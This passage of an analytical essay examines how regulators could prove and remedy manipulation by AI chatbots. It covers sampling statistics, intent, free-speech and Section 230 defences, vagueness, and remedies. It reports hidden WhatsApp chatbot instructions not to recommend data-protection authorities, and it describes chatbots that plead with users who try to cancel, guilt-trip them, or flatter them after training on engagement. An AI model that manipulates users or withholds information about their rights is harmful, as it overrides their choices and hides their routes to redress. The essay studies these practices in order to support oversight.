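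Internal warnings also help to prove knowledge, as they did against Amazon. Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI and Google, alleged that Google employees had worried about users reading too much meaning into a model's text, before some of its developers left to found Character.AI. Judge Conway thought this could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) objects that the judge could not yet consider whether either company had later fixed the problem. A regulator would therefore need to know who wrote each warning and what happened after it.

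### Hidden instructions for a WhatsApp chatbot

System prompts are easier to interpret than training records because companies write them in ordinary language. In October 2026, WIRED reported on instructions for a support chatbot at Meta's WhatsApp. The data-deletion company Redact had found them, and its chief executive describes the discovery in Saltman (2026), *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*. Redact read all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help centre. Across 80 of those pages, it found 102 blocks of text that were meant for an AI and did not appear on screen.

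Most of the blocks were harmless, but two concerned users' rights. WhatsApp users can delete an account only from inside the app, with a working phone number. For users who had lost their phone or number, one note instructed the chatbot to explain that WhatsApp deletes inactive accounts after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. It also included this instruction: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." The other note, for users who mentioned lawyers or courts, instructed the chatbot not to refer to privacy laws such as the GDPR, even if the user had brought them up, though it also contained the advice that users should consult a qualified legal professional.

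WhatsApp told WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug, which it had fixed. A spokesperson said the chatbots should concentrate on advice about WhatsApp and were "not to offer legal advice."

That answer explains the second note better than the first. Telling someone that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and WhatsApp's European privacy policy already does so. An EU authority could argue that leaving this out misled users who were deciding what to do about an account they could not delete. The authority could use the instruction itself to show what the company wanted, without a sample of chats, because the instruction was the same for everybody in that situation.

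The notes do not show whether the chatbot followed them, how many locked-out users asked it for help, or whether any of those users would otherwise have complained. They also do not tell the chatbot to use guilt or flattery. A model can learn to use both in training, so a harmless system prompt would be weak evidence that a chatbot is harmless.

Such evidence can also disappear quickly. *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026) reports that both notes were still there on the evening of 15 October, and that all 102 blocks had gone by the early hours of 18 October. The Internet Archive has copies of the earlier text, but most system prompts never appear on a public page. A regulator would have to ask for every past version and when the company used it.

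### How many conversations to read

Suppose a regulator obtains a random sample of chats and looks for one tactic, such as a plea to a customer who wants to leave. If the tactic appears in a share *p* of all chats, the probability that *n* random chats contain no example is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, a sample of 100 chats will contain no example about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The last column of the table assumes a service with ten million chats a day.

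| Share of chats with the tactic | Chance that 100 random chats show none | Chats needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Under 0.01% | 29 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 | 1,000 |

At 10 million chats a day, a manipulation rate of 0.1% means 10,000 cases a day, but nine out of ten samples of 100 chats would contain none. Finding one example also isn't enough to estimate the rate precisely. One plea in 299 chats is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to nearly 2%.

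Random sampling is inefficient if the tactic appears only on certain occasions. Suppose one chat in 1,000 is an attempt to cancel, and in half of those the assistant pleads with the user to stay. The regulator would need about 6,000 random chats for a 95% chance of finding a plea, but only five if it could pick out the cancellation attempts first.

Software could search all ten million chats, but its false flags would outnumber the real cases. Suppose 0.1% of the chats are manipulative, and the software catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the others. Each day it would correctly flag 9,000 chats and wrongly flag almost 100,000. The automated graders in the benchmark studies disagreed with people far more often than this example assumes, so human reviewers would still have to read a sample of the flagged chats.

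If the company has deleted its logs, the regulator can test the chatbot directly. It could open new accounts, send a cancellation request several hundred times in varied wording, and record the date and product version. If 40 of 200 replies contained a plea not to cancel, the rate would be 20%, with a plausible range of about 15% to 26%. But new accounts have no history for the assistant to exploit. A tester could see something like the remark about Meera's grandmother only after taking Tamil lessons for some time and confiding in the assistant.

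### What rate counts as a practice

Neither of the main consumer laws requires manipulation to occur at a minimum rate. Section 5 of the FTC Act covers unfair or deceptive "acts or practices", and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers "any act", so in principle a single false statement could be enough. But a model that produces millions of replies will occasionally write something terrible, and companies would learn little about what to fix if every such reply were a violation.

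An American appeals court raised a similar concern about California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a children's privacy law. The law forbids a business to use dark patterns to lead children into doing something "materially detrimental" to their health or wellbeing, if the business knows or has "reason to know" of the harm. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2026), the court upheld a preliminary block on that clause. One reason was that the clause refers to a single child, so a company with millions of young users could be liable whenever one of them suffered a harm that a regulator considered material.

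A better measure would be how often the tactic appears in chats where it could be used. In the cancellation example, the plea occurs in only 0.05% of all chats but in half of the cancellations, and the second figure better reflects how the company treats customers who want to leave. A tactic that appeared in one cancellation out of twenty would be hard to dismiss as an accident, particularly if a competitor's assistant cancelled without it. At one in 100,000, it could probably be dismissed as an accident, unless the result was as serious as encouraging self-harm.

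The threshold should also be lower once the company knows about the pleas. A company that learns its model makes 10,000 pleas a day and leaves it unchanged has accepted them as part of its service. If the company told the model to plead, that instruction is itself the practice, and the rate matters mainly for calculating the harm.

### Intent, and behaviour that nobody wrote

Most of the relevant tests do not require a regulator to prove that a company meant to manipulate anyone, but the company's knowledge often matters later, when the regulator wants to impose a fine.

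| Rule | Is intent necessary for a violation? | Where purpose or knowledge matters |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | No | Civil penalties for breaking a rule |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | No, in general | A few tests, such as the one for false time limits, refer to purpose |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | No, since distorting choices "in effect" is enough | Fines require intention or negligence |
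| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Unsettled, because of the word "purposefully" | Precautions can excuse incidental manipulation |
| India's trick question pattern | Yes, the wording must be "deliberate" | Part of the definition |
| California's children's code (clause blocked) | No, but the business must have reason to know of the harm | Up to $2,500 per child if negligent, $7,500 if intentional |

The word "designed" is harder to apply. California's definition of a dark pattern, which the children's code borrows, requires a design and a substantial effect on people's choices, but it doesn't say the designer must have intended that effect. A developer that rewards its model for long conversations has made a design choice, even if it didn't foresee that the model would plead with users to keep talking. On this reading, recurring pressure that emerged in training can count as designed. The case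 is much weaker for a single strange reply that nothing in the training encouraged.

According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states suing OpenAI treat some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and make them dependent. Sycophancy alone is weak evidence of this, because a model can learn to flatter simply because its raters enjoy flattery. The states' inference would be much stronger if records showed that OpenAI had identified the cause of the sycophancy and kept it because users stayed longer.

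A company can also point to its efforts to prevent the behaviour. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a Georgia court decided in OpenAI's favour in May 2025. The court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken its false statements as fact, and that OpenAI's work on reducing such errors showed it had not been negligent. These arguments would help less in a consumer-protection case. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes does not cover making users feel guilty for cancelling. Careful training is not a defence if the regulator doesn't have to prove negligence, though it might reduce a fine.

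### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, so American chatbot companies can argue that a law against manipulative replies is censorship. In her May 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive that output, as the Free Speech Center reports. The case settled before she had to decide whether this right defeated any of the claims.

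Critics found the first part of the ruling hard to defend. Conway wrote that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and Technology & Marketing Law Blog replies that speech consists of words strung together. The blog also rejects her distinction between defects in the app and ideas expressed in it, arguing that nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does.

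Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, gives a fuller version of the companies' argument. He argues first that Americans may receive information whatever its source. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If the government can't put even that small obstacle in a reader's way, Barthold argues, it can't decide what people may read from a language model. His second argument is that companies make editorial choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and build its guardrails, much as a newspaper editor does. On this view, a law against chatbots that are too friendly to minors restricts speech because of its content, so it would survive only if the government proved that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

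The First Amendment defence is weakest when a chatbot deceives people to sell them something. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so a chatbot's invented deadline should get no more protection than the same lie in an advertisement. The defence is much stronger when an AI companion says something affectionate to a user who isn't buying anything. Consumer law is also weakest in those cases, so an American regulator would often have a weaker claim and face a stronger defence at the same time.

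One of Barthold's examples suggests a safer rule. In 1943 the Supreme Court protected a Jehovah's Witness who took leaflets door to door, because the town had substituted its judgement for each householder's. A law that made a chatbot respect the user's refusal would leave that judgement with the user. Meera asked to cancel and turned down every offer, so a rule against asking her again would enforce her choice more than the government's preferences about conversation.

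A company that makes the editorial argument presents its training choices as its own expression, which will make it harder to argue that nobody designed the pressure those choices produced.

Other American decisions do not yet form a clear pattern. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that a federal judge blocked a ban on platform features that companies know can have harmful effects, because the ban covered too much protected speech. In the *NetChoice* case, by contrast, the trial judge thought the free-speech challenge to California's dark-pattern clause would probably fail, and the appeals court blocked the clause only because it was vague. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI is raising a First Amendment defence in a federal case over the Florida State University shooting,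 and that a victim's widow is contesting it.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, protects online services from liability as the publisher or speaker of content that somebody else provided, so people usually can't sue a social network over a user's post. A chatbot's reply has no outside author, so this defence looks weak.

Companies seem reluctant to test the Section 230 defence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* observes that nobody had materially raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text. It explains that companies would like protection both as speakers under the First Amendment and as mere hosts under Section 230, but that asking a court for both could lose them both. Technology & Marketing Law Blog suggests that Character.AI relied on its users' right to receive speech for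 a similar reason, because this let the company avoid saying who the speaker was.

Courts are also narrowing Section 230's protection in related cases. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes a ruling, *Bouck*, that let claims continue on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The ruling came early in the case, when the court had to assume the allegations were true, and it does not bind other courts. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026), the highest court in Massachusetts severely limited Section 230 in a case against Meta. That decision matters for regulators because a state brought the case.

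A company could still argue that the user is partly the author of what the chatbot says. Reason magazine quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who suggests that courts might treat a model and the person prompting it as "some kind of co-creators". This makes sense if a user works hard to get around a chatbot's safeguards, or writes the personality of a jealous vampire and publishes it for others to talk to, but it makes little sense for Meera, who only typed that she wanted to cancel.

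### Vagueness

American law also requires a statute to give people fair notice of what it prohibits, and courts apply this requirement more strictly when speech is involved. The *NetChoice* opinion found that California's dark-pattern clause probably failed this requirement because "materially detrimental" could cover anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings. The law's definition of a dark pattern did not clarify which of these harms counted. The words "reason to know" did not help either, since a company cannot know that it is causing a harm the law has not identified.

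The ruling would be a serious warning to anyone drafting a ban on chatbots that damage users' "wellbeing" or use "manipulative engagement techniques". The examples the court found too uncertain, hurt feelings and lost sleep, are typical results of conversational manipulation.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling does not mean that every law against dark patterns is too vague. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* points out that the court objected only to certain terms, which California could remove while keeping the ban on manipulation. It adds that newer children's codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina do not use those terms. A chatbot rule could be even more precise if it banned specific conduct, such as repeating an offer after a refusal or saying the assistant would suffer if the user left. A company can tell whether its assistant did either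 of these things without predicting how a particular child will feel.

### Users who want a warm or persuasive assistant

Many people like an affectionate chatbot, and some want one that argues with them. A user might ask a fitness assistant to be merciless if she tries to skip a run. Some people Shi and colleagues interviewed preferred a flattering reply even after recognising the flattery. A company can therefore argue that warmth is a benefit, which the FTC has to weigh against any injury in an unfairness case. The company can also argue that users could choose a colder product if they wanted one.

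The argument that users wanted the behaviour succeeds for much of a chatbot's warmth, but it is much less convincing when the user asked for something else. Someone who chose a loving companion did not thereby agree that it could later beg her to stay, and a runner who asked for pressure about exercise did not ask for pressure about her subscription. The company could test whether users want a behaviour by offering it as an option with a plain description. If hardly anyone switched on "plead with me when I try to leave", the company would struggle to maintain that users wanted it.

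### Remedies that fit a model

Kentucky has asked a court for a permanent injunction against Character.AI, civil penalties and the company's profits from the alleged violations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. An injunction needs to describe the behaviour it forbids, because an order simply to stop manipulating people would revive the dispute over vagueness.

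Changing the model's instructions is the quickest remedy. An order could require Meera's app to cancel at the first clear request and never to repeat an offer she has refused. But a model may not follow its instructions every time, so the order should also set a result the company must achieve. If the pressure continues, the company would have to retrain the model, for instance by no longer rewarding it for prolonging conversations. Retraining is slower and may change other things that users like. The order would also have to cover later models. Otherwise, the company could comply by retraining a model it was about to replace.

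Somebody then has to check the result. Belli notes that the AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, rely mainly on companies' own assessments, in which the company chooses the method and defines the harmful behaviour. European food law, by contrast, defines what is safe, and national authorities take samples. An independent tester could similarly sample cancellation conversations. If 299 test conversations in a row contained no plea, the tester could be 95% confident that the rate in such tests was below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it was below 0.1%, the tester would need 2,995 in a row without a plea. The tester would have to repeat the tests after every significant update, which is a reason to automate most of them.

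Enforcement and refunds require logs, but an order to keep every conversation would create a new privacy risk, because people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. A more proportionate order would make the company keep every version of its system prompt, its training targets and the results of its retention experiments. It could also require a random sample of chats with names removed, and a simple record of each request to cancel and what happened next.

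That record would identify the customers who asked to leave, encountered the forbidden tactic and kept paying. Amazon's settlement offers refunds on a similar basis. Some customers in the record would have stayed anyway, and a retention experiment can show roughly how many. If 30% of customers stayed after a plea and 20% after a neutral reply, the plea accounts for about a third of those who stayed after receiving it. A regulator could use that share to estimate the total loss, even though nobody could say which customers the plea had persuaded. Users of a free companion have no payments to recover, so the only useful remedy for them is a change in how the chatbot behaves.
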